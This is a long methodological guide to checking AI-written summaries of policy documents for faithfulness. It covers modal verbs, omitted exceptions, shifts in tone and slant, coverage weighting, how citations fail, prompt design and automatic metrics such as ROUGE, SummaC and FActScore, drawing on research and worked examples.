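A text search for "may", "must", "shall", "should", "if", "unless", "except", "until" and "only" finds most of the items in a long document. "May not" needs a careful look because it usually forbids something, but in ordinary speech it can mean "might not". "And" and "or" also matter in a list of conditions, since a tenant who must meet both conditions is worse off than one who needs to meet only one.

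The next step is to repeat the comparison in reverse, starting from the summary. The word "reduce" has no counterpart in the source, so a checker who worked only from the source's list of causal verbs could have missed it. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024), a study of headlines written by AI, has a useful scale for this step. "Associated with" and "linked to" report a correlation. A causal verb with "may", "might" or "probably" makes a hedged causal claim, and a causal verb alone makes a direct one. The summary's wording should be no stronger on this scale than the source's.

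Finally, a check of modal verbs should cover the rest of the phrase, because a search for "must" finds both "must repair" and the weaker "must try to repair". The noun can also change in a summary, for instance from "licensed property" to "rented home", which would include homes that need no license.

The corrected summary reads:

> From 1 April 2027, the council may inspect licensed properties unless the tenant objects in writing. Landlords must repair a heating fault within 14 days of a tenant's report. Complaints fell by 12% in the six districts that held inspections in the 2024 pilot.

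This version is only six words shorter than the source, because the source had few unnecessary words. If that is still too long, cutting a minor provision completely is usually safer than keeping it without its exception. A reader who sees nothing about inspections may look them up, but one who reads "The council may inspect licensed properties" will probably assume that this is the whole rule.

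## Checking emphasis and omissions

Cutting minor provisions is often the safest way to shorten a summary. But if the model misjudges which provisions are minor, the summary can mislead even when every sentence is true, every opinion is attributed and every "may" is preserved.

In the EBU study of AI assistants, journalists found significant problems with missing context in 14% of answers, more than twice the rate for editorialization. Copilot had the highest rate of missing context, at 23%, which the Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed to its short answers. When the Czech broadcaster ČRo asked what China exports, Copilot used an article about a radio debate between two opposing views but mentioned only one of them.

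The order of points and the space each one gets also matter. If a summary of a housing bill spends three sentences on a tenants' helpline and half a sentence on faster evictions, the bill will look more favorable to tenants than it is, especially if the helpline comes first.

Adjectives can also add judgment to a summary. ChatGPT wrote of "positive steps in the fight against climate change" in an answer for the Dutch broadcaster NOS/NPO, which objected that some people would call the same measures inadequate or harmful. A closing remark such as "Overall, the bill is an important step forward" is also a judgment, even though it reads like a conclusion from the sentences before it, and the checker can delete it.

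### 25 of 219, or 25 of 29

The Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better. Part of the answer was that climate change had intensified 25 of "the 219 analyzed extreme weather events in 2024".

ChatGPT's source also said that World Weather Attribution, a research group that studies how climate change affects extreme weather, had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29 in detail. The group found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29.

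| Version | Calculation | Share intensified |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer | 25 ÷ 219 | 11% |
| The source | 25 ÷ 29 | 86% |

ChatGPT's answer would probably lead readers to conclude that climate change has little to do with most extreme weather, which is nearly the opposite of what the source suggests. The answer treats the 190 events that nobody investigated as if researchers had found that climate change didn't intensify them. The share of all 219 events that climate change intensified could be anywhere from 11%, if it intensified none of those 190, to 98%, if it intensified all of them.

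The word "analyzed" is wrong because the group analyzed only 29 events. Deleting it wouldn't help much, since "25 of the 219 events" still leads the reader to 11%.

The 86% figure describes only the 29 events that the group studied, so "climate change intensifies 86% of extreme weather" would be an overgeneralization. The original report, World Weather Attribution's *When Risks Become Reality* (2024), also counts 26 events, not 25, and Hughes (2024), writing for Euronews, gives the figure as 26 of 29, or 90%. The difference is small, but anyone quoting the number should take it from the original report.

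The same mistake is easy to make with inspection reports and evaluations. "The inspectorate found breaches at 25 of 219 sites" makes breaches seem rare if the summary omits that inspectors visited only 29 sites. For every fraction in a summary, a checker should find out how many cases the investigators examined. A good correction of ChatGPT's sentence gives all three numbers: "Of 219 extreme weather events, researchers studied 29 and found that climate change had intensified 25."

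### How summaries change the tone

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that models changed the sentiment of the text in 26.42% of cases. The six models were mostly small, and the only closed one was the old GPT-3.5-turbo, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. (The team also tested whether the summaries affected what readers would buy, and they did.)

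An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail on four of the models. These models summarized 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labeled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The score was the share of summaries whose label differed from the source's.

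Outright reversals were rare. Between 9% and 13% of interview summaries went from negative to neutral, depending on the model, and 7% to 9% went from neutral to negative. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

Some of these changes may be disagreements about how to label a mixed text. In one review, a customer likes a tablet's apps and appearance but complains about its storage and returns it. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral and the summary negative. But the summary mentions both the good points and the return, and many readers would call it fair.

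Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent test in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. In February and March 2026, they summarized each of 13,777 political news articles from 15 American outlets using the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, producing 41,331 summaries. On average, only 2.5% of the sentences in a summary contradicted the article, but the tone often changed.

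| Tone | Articles with it whose summaries had less | Articles without it whose summaries added it |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56% | 2% |
| Negativity | 35% | 9% |
| Fear | 21% | 12% |

Anger can be part of a policy document's content, so a summary that calms the wording can lose information, even though calmer wording probably improves clickbait. If 200 residents write furious letters about a landfill and the summary has them "raising concerns", the council doesn't learn how angry they are, which is part of what it held the consultation to find out. Xia and colleagues make a similar point about journalism, where tone can indicate how urgent or important an event is.

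The percentages are less reliable than you would expect from the sample size. Language models labeled the texts for anger and fear, and in a check on 25 articles and their summaries, they matched human labels 80% of the time for anger and 74% for fear. Such errors can make summaries look calmer than the articles even when they aren't. If a model wrongly labels a calm article angry, it will probably label the summary correctly, and the pair then counts as a reduction in anger.

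### Political slant

The browsers also toned down political slant, in 28% of summaries of left-leaning articles and 33% of summaries of right-leaning ones. About 95% of neutral articles stayed neutral. Edge was less even-handed than the other two, toning down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. All three browsers softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them (41% versus 23% on average). Xia and colleagues think this may only reflect how the articles expressed those views.

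Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, also found a drift toward the center. They had nine models summarize 1,000 news articles under different instructions, then had Gemini 3 Pro label the summaries. When the models were told to write from the right, only 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's summaries and 83% of Grok 4's were labeled "right". Most of the summaries that missed were labeled "center".

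This evidence is weaker than it looks because Gemini 3 Pro was a poor judge. On whole articles, it agreed little with the reference labels (kappa 0.205, where 0 is chance agreement) and overused the label "center". Some of the apparent drift may therefore come from labeling errors.

Summaries of several articles at once gave a different result. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open-weight models summarize sets of articles from left, center and right outlets on the same event. The summaries underrepresented the centrist perspective and overrepresented the partisan ones, and the largest models were no fairer than the mid-sized ones. Both findings can be true, since a model may soften the wording of a partisan article and still take most of its material from partisan articles when it summarizes a mixed set.

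AI summaries also don't simply lean to one side. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared "neutral" summaries by four models with left-wing and right-wing coverage of the same 1,018 events. Summaries that closely resembled both sides' coverage tended to be nearer the right's, while those with a moderate resemblance tended to be nearer the left's.

### Beginnings and middles

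Models can also favor material because of where it appears. Alessa and colleagues split each source into thirds and measured how similar the summary was to each. They counted a summary as favoring the start if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05, which happened in 10.12% of cases in the published version. In many documents the start deserves more emphasis, and the measure doesn't account for this.

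Changing the order of the same texts is a better test. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three articles about abortion in all six possible orders. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, by about 0.02 to 0.04 on average on a similarity measure. Ma found no significant effect on measures of shared wording or factual consistency. Huang and colleagues also varied the order and found no significant effect in the 13 models they tested, so this bias may be small for a few short articles.

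The problem was clearer in parliamentary debates, which are much closer to policy work. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize European Parliament debates and checked how well the summaries represented each speaker. The models systematically left out speeches from the middle of a debate. They also covered left-of-center parties better and represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully.

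Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" didn't help, but having them work in stages did. The model first summarized each speech separately, under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal, and then combined the results. This significantly reduced the effect of speaking order in every model, but differences by party and language remained.

*Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found that models also neglected the middle of long documents when picking out evidence. The reference summaries in most of its test sets drew evenly on the whole text. A checker with only ten minutes should probably use them to check the middle of the document.

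### What models treat as important

Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, measured how much summaries of court decisions leave out. They used 1,049 Canadian legal cases in which annotators had marked the sentences stating issues, reasons and conclusions. The marked sentences made up under 8% of the decisions but two thirds of the human-written summaries. A model split each key argument into atomic claims, and a model judge labeled each claim as covered, missing or wrong. An argument's score was the share of its claims that the summary covered, and a summary's score was the average of its argument scores.

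In one example, the conclusion was that the defendant was 10% at fault for a car accident and the plaintiff 90%. If those count as two claims and the summary includes only the first, the argument scores 0.5.

The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.73, compared with 0.98 for the human summaries. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so newer and larger ones may do better. The judge was also imperfect, as its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with legal experts' ratings. Still, the method separates omissions from errors, unlike a single accuracy score.

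*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) gives reasons not to rely on asking the model which points matter. The study had 13 models summarize medical abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, and tracked which questions the summaries could still answer as they got shorter. The models' choices were consistent but only weakly matched the importance ratings of 18 experts, and asking the models directly didn't reveal their priorities. Different models also tended to keep similar things, so a second model's approval is weak evidence that the selection is right.

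### A coverage check on a bill with five provisions

A person who knows the subject should therefore set the priorities. Take an invented bill on reusable cups:

1. A café must refund the deposit on a reusable cup when a customer returns it.
2. A café must keep records of refunds for three years.
3. The regulator may fine a café up to €5,000 for each breach.
4. The Minister may extend the café duties to supermarkets.
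5. The government must run a national campaign for reusable cups, with advertising in schools and stations and a yearly poster prize.

A model summarizes it in 60 words:

> The bill launches a national campaign to promote reusable cups, with advertising in schools and stations and a yearly prize for the best poster. Cafés must refund the deposit on reusable cups that their customers return. They must keep records of refunds for three years. The Minister may later include supermarkets. Overall, the bill is a welcome step against waste.

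Everything in the summary before its last sentence is true. To check the emphasis, a reviewer can list the provisions from the bill, not from the summary, and ask a subject expert to divide 100 points among them by how much each matters to a particular reader. The expert should do this before seeing the summary, because the summary's choices may start to look natural once someone has read it. The reviewer can then count the words each provision gets in the summary.

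| Provision | Expert's points for a café owner | Words | Share of summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 35 | 12 | 20% |
| Records | 20 | 9 | 15% |
| Fines | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Supermarkets | 5 | 6 | 10% |
| Campaign | 10 | 24 | 40% |
| Closing remark | none | 9 | 15% |

The summary puts the campaign first and gives it four times the weight it has in the policy document. It also omits the fines. A café owner reading it would think the policy was mainly a publicity campaign with some paperwork, and might put off the paperwork.

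The gap for records, 15% against 20 points, isn't worth worrying about. Word counts are a crude measure, since a huge fine takes no more words than a small one, and a provision with three exceptions needs more space than its importance suggests. As a rough guide, look again at any provision that has 10 points or more and no words, or a share more than double its points. Here is a better version:

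> This summary for café owners focuses on duties and penalties. Cafés must refund the deposit on reusable cups that their customers return and keep refund records for three years. The regulator may fine a café up to €5,000 for each breach. The bill also sets up a national awareness campaign and lets the Minister include supermarkets later.

Excluding the opening label, supermarkets still get 7 of the 48 words (15%) for 5 points. That is harmless, because even a minor provision needs a few words.

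### Important to whom?

The weights in the table are for a café owner. An expert working for the regulator might give 30 points to fines, 25 to records, 20 each to refunds and supermarkets, and 5 to the campaign. For a supermarket chain, the Minister's power could matter more than the rest of the bill.

Averaging these weights would produce a summary that suits nobody very well. Picking a reader and stating the choice is better, as in the label "For café owners, on duties and penalties". A regulator who sees that label knows to look elsewhere for the Minister's powers. Some omissions would still be faults in a summary with that label, such as leaving out the fines.

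Experts may disagree about what matters even to the same reader. In the data that Elaraby and Litman used to test their method, two legal experts rated how well 90 summaries covered the key arguments, and their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.46). Two experts can weight a bill's provisions separately and then discuss any provision where their weights differ widely. The weights may differ because the experts pictured different readers.

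Summarizing consultation responses also involves choosing how much space to give each side. Huang and colleagues measure fairness both by whether each side gets equal space and by whether the space matches each side's share of the source. If 180 respondents oppose a rule and 20 support it, equal space gives each side half the summary, while proportional space gives opponents 90%. Equal space can make a lopsided response look close, and proportional space favors whoever organizes the most copies of the same letter. The summary can avoid both problems by giving the numbers, mentioning any identical letters, and using the space for the different arguments.

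## Instructing the model and laying out the summary

Every check so far starts from a finished summary. The person commissioning the summary can avoid some of that work by controlling how the model produces it. A general request for accuracy isn't enough, and in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests of older models it made overgeneralization more likely. These steps are more specific:

1. Fix the reader and the question.
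2. Supply the complete text and state its status.
3. Have the model copy out the passages that bear on the question.
4. Have it write the report from those passages, with a citation for every sentence.
5. Write any interpretation separately, with its author and grounds.
6. Remove every statement that has no passage behind it.

No published test appears to cover the whole sequence on policy documents. The evidence for the separate steps comes mostly from question answering and news, and some of it is mixed.

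### Fixing the question and supplying the text

Suppose the reader of the emissions summary owns a plant with 30 employees and asks, "Do I have to report emissions, and from when?" The exemption is essential to answering that question, while the Minister's hopes about investment matter little. The question also allows the model to answer "the text does not say", which the instruction "summarize this" doesn't prompt it to do.

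The text should carry a label such as "bill as introduced", "as amended in committee on 3 March" or "in force", because a model may have seen an earlier version in training and repeat it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured a related problem, how often models answer from memory when they have been given a source. They gave six small open-weight models questions and relevant passages, changed a fact such as a date throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that still gave the old date had relied on memory rather than the passages. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory, depending on the model.

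Those tests moved dates by 18 to 40 years, far more than an amendment that postpones an exemption from 2027 to 2029. When dates moved by two to five years, the rates for the two models tested were 4.6% and 8.5%. The questions were mainly about well-documented facts, so the risk is probably greatest for a famous law that has just changed and smallest for an obscure new bill.

The prompt should include the complete text if it fits. With retrieval, the model receives only the passages that a search finds, and a search for "emissions report" can miss a definition in section 2 or an exemption in a schedule. In a collection of similar legal documents, the search may also return a passage from the wrong document. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) reports that attaching a short summary of the parent document to each passage strongly reduces this error.

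Some evidence also favors retrieval. NotebookLM, which uses it, had the lowest error rate in the TikTok tests. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found that retrieval improved citations more than anything else they tried. But they compared it with plain prompting, mostly on one small model, so their result doesn't show that retrieval beats supplying the complete text. An office summarizing 4,000 consultation responses may have to use retrieval anyway, because the complete text may be too long to supply.

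A model may not use everything it is given. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 frontier models on summarizing legal cases, many with over 100,000 tokens of documents. The models were more likely to omit key information than to invent it. They handled filing dates well but struggled with settlements, and they did worse on longer cases. A very long bill may need to go through the model in parts, with the definitions and exceptions included with each part.

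### Copying passages before writing

In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had a model copy out relevant passages, group them by planned sentence, and write each sentence from its group. The copied passages served as the citations. The table compares this method with having the same model, Gemini, cite whole sources as it wrote.

| Task | Method | Sentences with support | Cited text per sentence |
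|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of several articles | Cite while writing | 88.7% | 844 tokens |
| Summaries of several articles | Copy passages first | 79.5% | 93 tokens |
| Long answers to questions | Cite while writing | 49.8% | 2,153 tokens |
| Long answers to questions | Copy passages first | 78.7% | 65 tokens |

An automatic check produced the support figures. Copying first improved support for answers but not for summaries, although the citations it was compared with were nine times as long and so had more chances to contain some support. Copying first more clearly helped human checkers, cutting their effort by more than half because they had less to read.

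Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, got less encouraging results from GPT-4.1. Two raters scored its summaries of scientific papers, tables and how-to articles out of five. When the model extracted key sentences before summarizing, faithfulness fell from 4.22 to 3.98 and completeness from 3.82 to 2.77. In an article on cutting vegetables, the extraction missed the final cut, so the summary did too. Another method, which summarized the article in parts and combined the results, applied a length recommended for cooked vegetables to all vegetables. This is the same kind of mistake as dropping "unless the tenant objects".

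GPT-5 scored highest for faithfulness, at 4.42, with a plain prompt. A strong model may therefore gain little accuracy from extracting passages first. The better reason to extract them is that a person can check the list before the model writes the summary. The list should err on the long side and include every provision the subject expert considers important for this reader, with its conditions.

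The copied passages need checking too. In one example from *RA-MTR* (2025), Llama-3-8B mixed words from the surrounding text into a quotation it was supposed to copy. An exact text search catches this. Slobodkin and colleagues' software dropped any passage it couldn't find in the source, but with a statute it is better to find the correct wording, because the dropped passage might be the exemption.

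### Citing every sentence

Hagar and colleagues recommend requiring a passage marker for every claim. Droste, Harries and colleagues (2026) describe one way to do this in *sui-1*. They trained a model to summarize parliamentary and other documents. Their software gives each source sentence a code, and the model puts the right code after each claim. A program can then check that the codes exist.

Four open-weight models without this training followed the formatting rules in only 14% to 41% of cases, according to a model judge. The trained model followed them in 90% of cases, and an unnamed frontier model in 93%. An office that uses a small general-purpose model can expect missing or malformed citations.

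Citing a single sentence often works badly, even though it looks precise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, divided documents into blocks of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models cite the blocks. When they compared statements that cited similar amounts of text, the smallest blocks never gave the best results. On government reports, one model's citation score (maximum 1) rose from 0.653 with two-sentence blocks to 0.901 with 16-sentence blocks.

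Larger blocks are more likely to count as relevant, because only part of a block has to be relevant. This can't explain the whole pattern, because scores for whether the cited text fully supported the statement usually got worse again at the largest sizes.

For a statute, the natural block to cite is the whole provision. If the emissions clause is clause 4, a citation to only its first sentence would lead the plant owner to the reporting power but not to the exemption in the next sentence. The summary can cite all of clause 4 and quote the few deciding words beside the citation, so the reader doesn't have to search for them.

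The model can cite as it writes or add citations to a finished draft. In the experiments by Saxena and colleagues, human reviewers found all claims properly supported in 78% of answers with citations added afterward, against 69% of answers with citations written along the way. On a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing was 94% correct but covered 27% of the expected sources, while citing afterward was 75% correct and covered 74%. Adding citations afterward may suit a summary that needs a citation for every sentence, but it makes the checks below more important.

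### How citations fail

A citation can point to a real passage that doesn't support the sentence. For example, a summary might include the sentence "Operators must report emissions every year (clause 4)". Clause 4 concerns annual reports, but its wording is "may require". A program that only looks for the clause number will pass the sentence, so a reviewer has to read the clause.

In other cases, the model writes a sentence from memory and then attaches a citation that seems to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate this with the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". A citation to a document that contains this fact is correct, but they call it faithful only if the document also influenced the answer. This sense of faithfulness differs from the faithfulness of a summary. A model that wrote the answer from memory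 might still cite a document that contains the fact, or it might match the word "Berlin" and cite one about the city's nightlife.

In their experiment, up to 57% of citations appeared to be attached after the fact. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the method on a smaller model and added a control. They copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited, then asked again. The citation moved to that passage for 2.9% to 14.8% of claims, depending on the dataset, although the original passage was still there. In one case, the model cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon as the source for Heath Ledger playing the Joker.

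Three versions of the model given extra training that rewarded correct answers did no better. Statutes repeat phrases such as "an operator of a covered facility" in many clauses, so a model that matches words could easily cite the wrong clause.

Citations also didn't reveal which claims came from memory in the experiment with changed facts. In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of such claims had a citation. Entailment models, which estimate whether a passage supports a claim, did no better than chance at finding them. A simple text search would have worked, because the old date no longer appeared in the cited passage. A reviewer should therefore search the cited passage for every number, date and name in the sentence.

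If the clause supports the sentence, how the model arrived at that sentence matters little to the reader. The danger is that the clause has changed since the model was trained.

### A second pass for added interpretation

Step 5 puts interpretation outside the report. A model can suggest an interpretation, but a named person or team should adopt it, because readers can question them and hold them responsible. The grounds for an interpretation are the passages or outside facts it rests on. As with advice, it is safer to ask for interpretation in a separate request.

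The report will still contain some interpretation, so a second pass should check only for that. Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, had models judge news summaries and then edit the faulty ones, for up to five rounds. The results improved when the model identified the faulty words or the type of error before editing. When the models judged and edited in the same session, they changed far fewer of the faulty summaries. The second pass should therefore start in a new session with only the source and the summary.

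Their editing results are harder to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B changed 99% of the faulty summaries, but that figure counts any change, right or wrong. One automatic measure of consistency rose from 2.43 to 3.64, while two others rose by less than 0.02. It seems safer to have the model flag words and let a person correct them.

Their list of error types covers wrong names, times and links between statements, but has no category for value words, changes in legal force or failures to say who made a statement. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), which checks one summary sentence at a time, has a similar gap. Its rule of rejecting doubtful sentences is worth copying. But the prompt also allows stylistic paraphrases because "only factual content matters", and a model could easily accept "polluters" as a paraphrase of "operators".

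The end of a summary deserves extra attention. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's short summaries of the longest Wikipedia texts scored 0.80 for faithfulness in the first fifth and 0.63 in the last fifth.

Removing unsupported statements can also reduce coverage. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested ways to repair research briefs written by a small model. Dropping or re-citing weak claims raised faithfulness from 0.437 to between 0.659 and 0.689, but lowered the share of relevant papers cited from 38.5% to between 26.7% and 29.9%. A reviewer should look for a missing passage before deleting a statement, and repeat the coverage check afterward.

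### A sample instruction

This instruction covers the first four steps for the plant owner:

> Summarize the attached documents for the owner of a plant with 30 employees, who asks, "Do I have to report emissions, and from when?" Document 1 is the complete emissions law, now in force. Document 2 is the Minister's explanatory statement, which is not law. First, copy every passage that bears on the question, word for word, with its clause number. Include the definitions, conditions, exceptions and dates that limit those passages. Then fill in one table row per provision, using only the copied passages. Keep words such as "may", "must" and "unless" as they are in the source. Name whoever holds each opinion or forecast. Give a purpose or cause only if a passage gives it. Leave the interpretation column empty. If the documents do not answer part of the question, write "The text does not say".

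The second pass gets its own instruction, in a new session:

> Compare each sentence of the summary with the source. Quote any words that add a motive, a cause, a value judgment or greater certainty, that change what the source requires or whom it covers, or that leave out a speaker. Beside them, quote the closest words in the source, or write "none". When in doubt, quote the words. Do not rewrite anything.

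### The emissions summary in the new layout

The faulty summary read: "The law cracks down on polluters by forcing all facilities to report emissions each year, which will drive investment in cleaner equipment." The second pass should flag six of its seven errors. It might miss the omitted exemption, because it mainly checks the words that are present. The extraction step is meant to catch that.

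With the interpretation column filled in by a policy team, the finished table looks like this:

| Provision | What the text says | Who says it | Supporting words | Labeled interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 4 | The Agency may require an operator of a covered facility to submit an annual emissions report. An operator with fewer than 50 employees is exempt until 1 January 2029. | The law | "may require"; "covered facility"; "fewer than 50 employees is exempt until 1 January 2029" | Policy team: A plant with 30 employees is probably exempt until 2029. Grounds: the limit of 50, though the clause does not specify whether it applies to the plant or the whole company. |
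| Explanatory statement | The Minister considers that reporting will encourage investment in cleaner equipment. | The Minister | "considers that reporting will encourage investment" | None |

The owner can't tell from the table whether the plant is a "covered facility", because the two passages in the example don't define the term. If the model had the complete law, it could add a row for the definition.

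The office can keep the table for reviewers and send the owner a short text:

> The Agency may require operators of covered facilities to submit an annual emissions report, but operators with fewer than 50 employees are exempt until 1 January 2029 (clause 4). The Minister considers that reporting will encourage investment in cleaner equipment (explanatory statement).
>
> Policy team's interpretation: A plant with 30 employees is probably exempt until 2029, unless it belongs to a larger company and the limit applies to all of that company's staff.

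### When readers want a judgment

The report part of that text has 42 words, compared with 22 in the faulty summary and 40 in the source. A long bill leaves much more room for cutting, but the method will still produce longer summaries than a free paraphrase. The prose is also stiffer, because it repeats the law's own terms and puts a reference after every sentence. Yuan and Zhang found a similar trade-off in summaries without citations. GPT-5's summaries were the most faithful and complete, but also the least concise. If the text is too long, the office can leave out minor provisions entirely.

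Some readers will find even a perfect report unhelpful. The plant owner asked a yes-or-no question, but the report leaves the owner to work out how clause 4 applies to the plant. The policy team's sentence comes much closer to an answer. A labeled analysis is better when the reader has to act, the answer depends on facts outside the document, and someone qualified can take responsibility for the analysis. For example, a minister deciding whether to extend the exemption needs an estimate of how many firms it covers and a view on whether they could cope without it, neither of which is in clause 4.

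A bare report suits documents that both sides of a dispute will use, as well as public websites. It is also better when nobody has time to review the analysis, because readers may trust an unchecked judgment more than they should if it has a policy team's name on it.

A busy reader may want the judgment first, and the summary can start with it if the same sentence labels it as a judgment, as in "The policy team thinks your plant is probably exempt until 2029 (clause 4)." People copy single sentences into emails and speeches, and a label that appears only in a column heading won't be copied with them.

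## Measuring faithfulness automatically

A reviewer can check one summary by hand against a table like the one for clause 4. An office that produces hundreds of summaries a month, or has to choose between two models, needs a faster method. Researchers have built many programs that score a summary for faithfulness. Most use one of five methods: counting the words the summary shares with the source, testing whether the source entails each sentence, comparing answers drawn from the summary and the source to the same questions, splitting the summary into single claims and checking each one, or prompting a language model to judge the summary.

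These scores can roughly sort summaries and catch many obvious errors. But their developers designed them mainly to detect invented facts, and a summary full of added interpretation can still score well.

### Word overlap and BillSum

The oldest family compares a summary with a reference summary that a person wrote. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, defined the best-known version. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that also appear in the summary:

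> ROUGE-N = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. For example, the reference "The Agency may require operators of covered facilities to report emissions yearly" has 12 words and 11 pairs.

| Summary | Accurate? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Agency must require operators of covered facilities to report emissions yearly." | No | 11/12 = 0.92 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
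| "If the Agency asks, operators of covered facilities have to send it annual emissions data." | Yes | 8/12 = 0.67 | 4/11 = 0.36 |

The first summary turns a power into a duty but changes only one word, so it scores higher. In a starker example from Lin, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and ROUGE-2 gives the same score to "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". ROUGE-L, a variant that rewards words in the same order, scores those two differently (0.75 against 0.5), but it would still give the "must" sentence 0.92.

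Researchers used to score bill summaries this way. Kornilova and Eidelman (2019), in *BillSum*, collected 22,218 bills from the U.S. Congress with their official CRS summaries, and 1,237 California bills with summaries by the state's Legislative Counsel. They scored several summarizing programs by ROUGE F-score, which combines recall (how much of the reference the summary covers) with precision (how much of the summary matches the reference):

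> F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They chose the F-score because it reflects both completeness and conciseness. Faithfulness was less of a worry because their programs only selected and copied sentences from the bill. The best program had a ROUGE-1 score of 40.8% on the congressional bills. Even an "oracle" that could see the official summary when picking sentences reached only 45.1%, presumably because CRS analysts write summaries in their own words.

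The BillSum scores are now mainly of historical interest, because today's models write new sentences and an overlap score can't distinguish a good paraphrase from a bad one. According to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026), research on legal summaries has repeatedly found ROUGE inadequate, partly because it misses paraphrases and doesn't test factual accuracy.

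### Entailment scores

Entailment scores compare the summary with the source, so they need no reference summary. Giving an entailment model the whole document and the whole summary at once, the obvious method, can fail badly. In an example from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a model assigned a 0.91 probability of entailment to a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support in the document.

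Their solution was to split both texts into sentences. The model estimates Eᵢⱼ, the probability that sentence i of the document entails sentence j of the summary. The program keeps the highest value for each summary sentence and averages those values over the N sentences:

> Score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

In the example, the highest values were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the score was 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence it would have been 0.985.

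Keeping only the highest value causes errors when a rule has exceptions. For example, the first sentence of the emissions clause seems to strongly support the summary "The Agency may require any operator of a covered facility to report". The exemption in the next sentence shows that "any" is wrong, but it can't lower the score because the program keeps only the stronger match.

AlignScore, a later measure, should have less of this problem. It compares each summary sentence with source chunks of roughly 350 tokens, as *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains, so a rule and its exemption will often be in the same chunk. Like SummaC, it then takes each sentence's highest score and averages these scores. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small model, trained on realistic errors written by GPT-4, that can combine information from several sentences.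 The model matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

Other scores use a cut-off. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored 1,800 AI summaries of clinical trials by the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5, so a sentence at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.99.

### Questions and answers

The third family treats a summary as faithful if it answers questions in the same way as its source. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes three steps. One model writes questions whose answers are names or key phrases in the summary, another answers them from the source, and a program compares the two sets of answers. With Q questions, a simple version of the score is:

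> Score = (1/Q) × Σ similarity(answer in summary, answer in source)

Here is how it might go for the faulty emissions summary.

| Question | Answer in the summary | Answer in the source | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which facilities have to report? | All facilities | Covered facilities | Partial |
| What will reporting drive? | Investment in cleaner equipment | Investment in cleaner equipment | Full |
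| Who is the law cracking down on? | Polluters | None | None |

The second row gets full marks, although the source only reports what the Minister considers likely. Because the answers are names and phrases, the program is also unlikely to produce a question about whether the reports are compulsory or who made the forecast.

The third row works only if the answering model can detect when the source has no answer. *QuestEval* (2021) therefore includes "unanswerable" as a possible output. In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared the components of such systems and found that writing the questions and detecting unanswerable ones were critical to performance. Their improved version beat earlier question-answering measures by 14% on average, and combining it with an entailment score improved results further.

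Evaluators can also reverse the method by writing questions from the source, such as "Until when are small operators exempt?", to find what the summary leaves out.

### Atomic claims

*FActScore* (2023) splits a text into atomic claims and reports the share that a source supports. If y is the text, A is its set of claims and C is the source, then:

> f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ I[C supports a], for each claim a in A

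I is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't.

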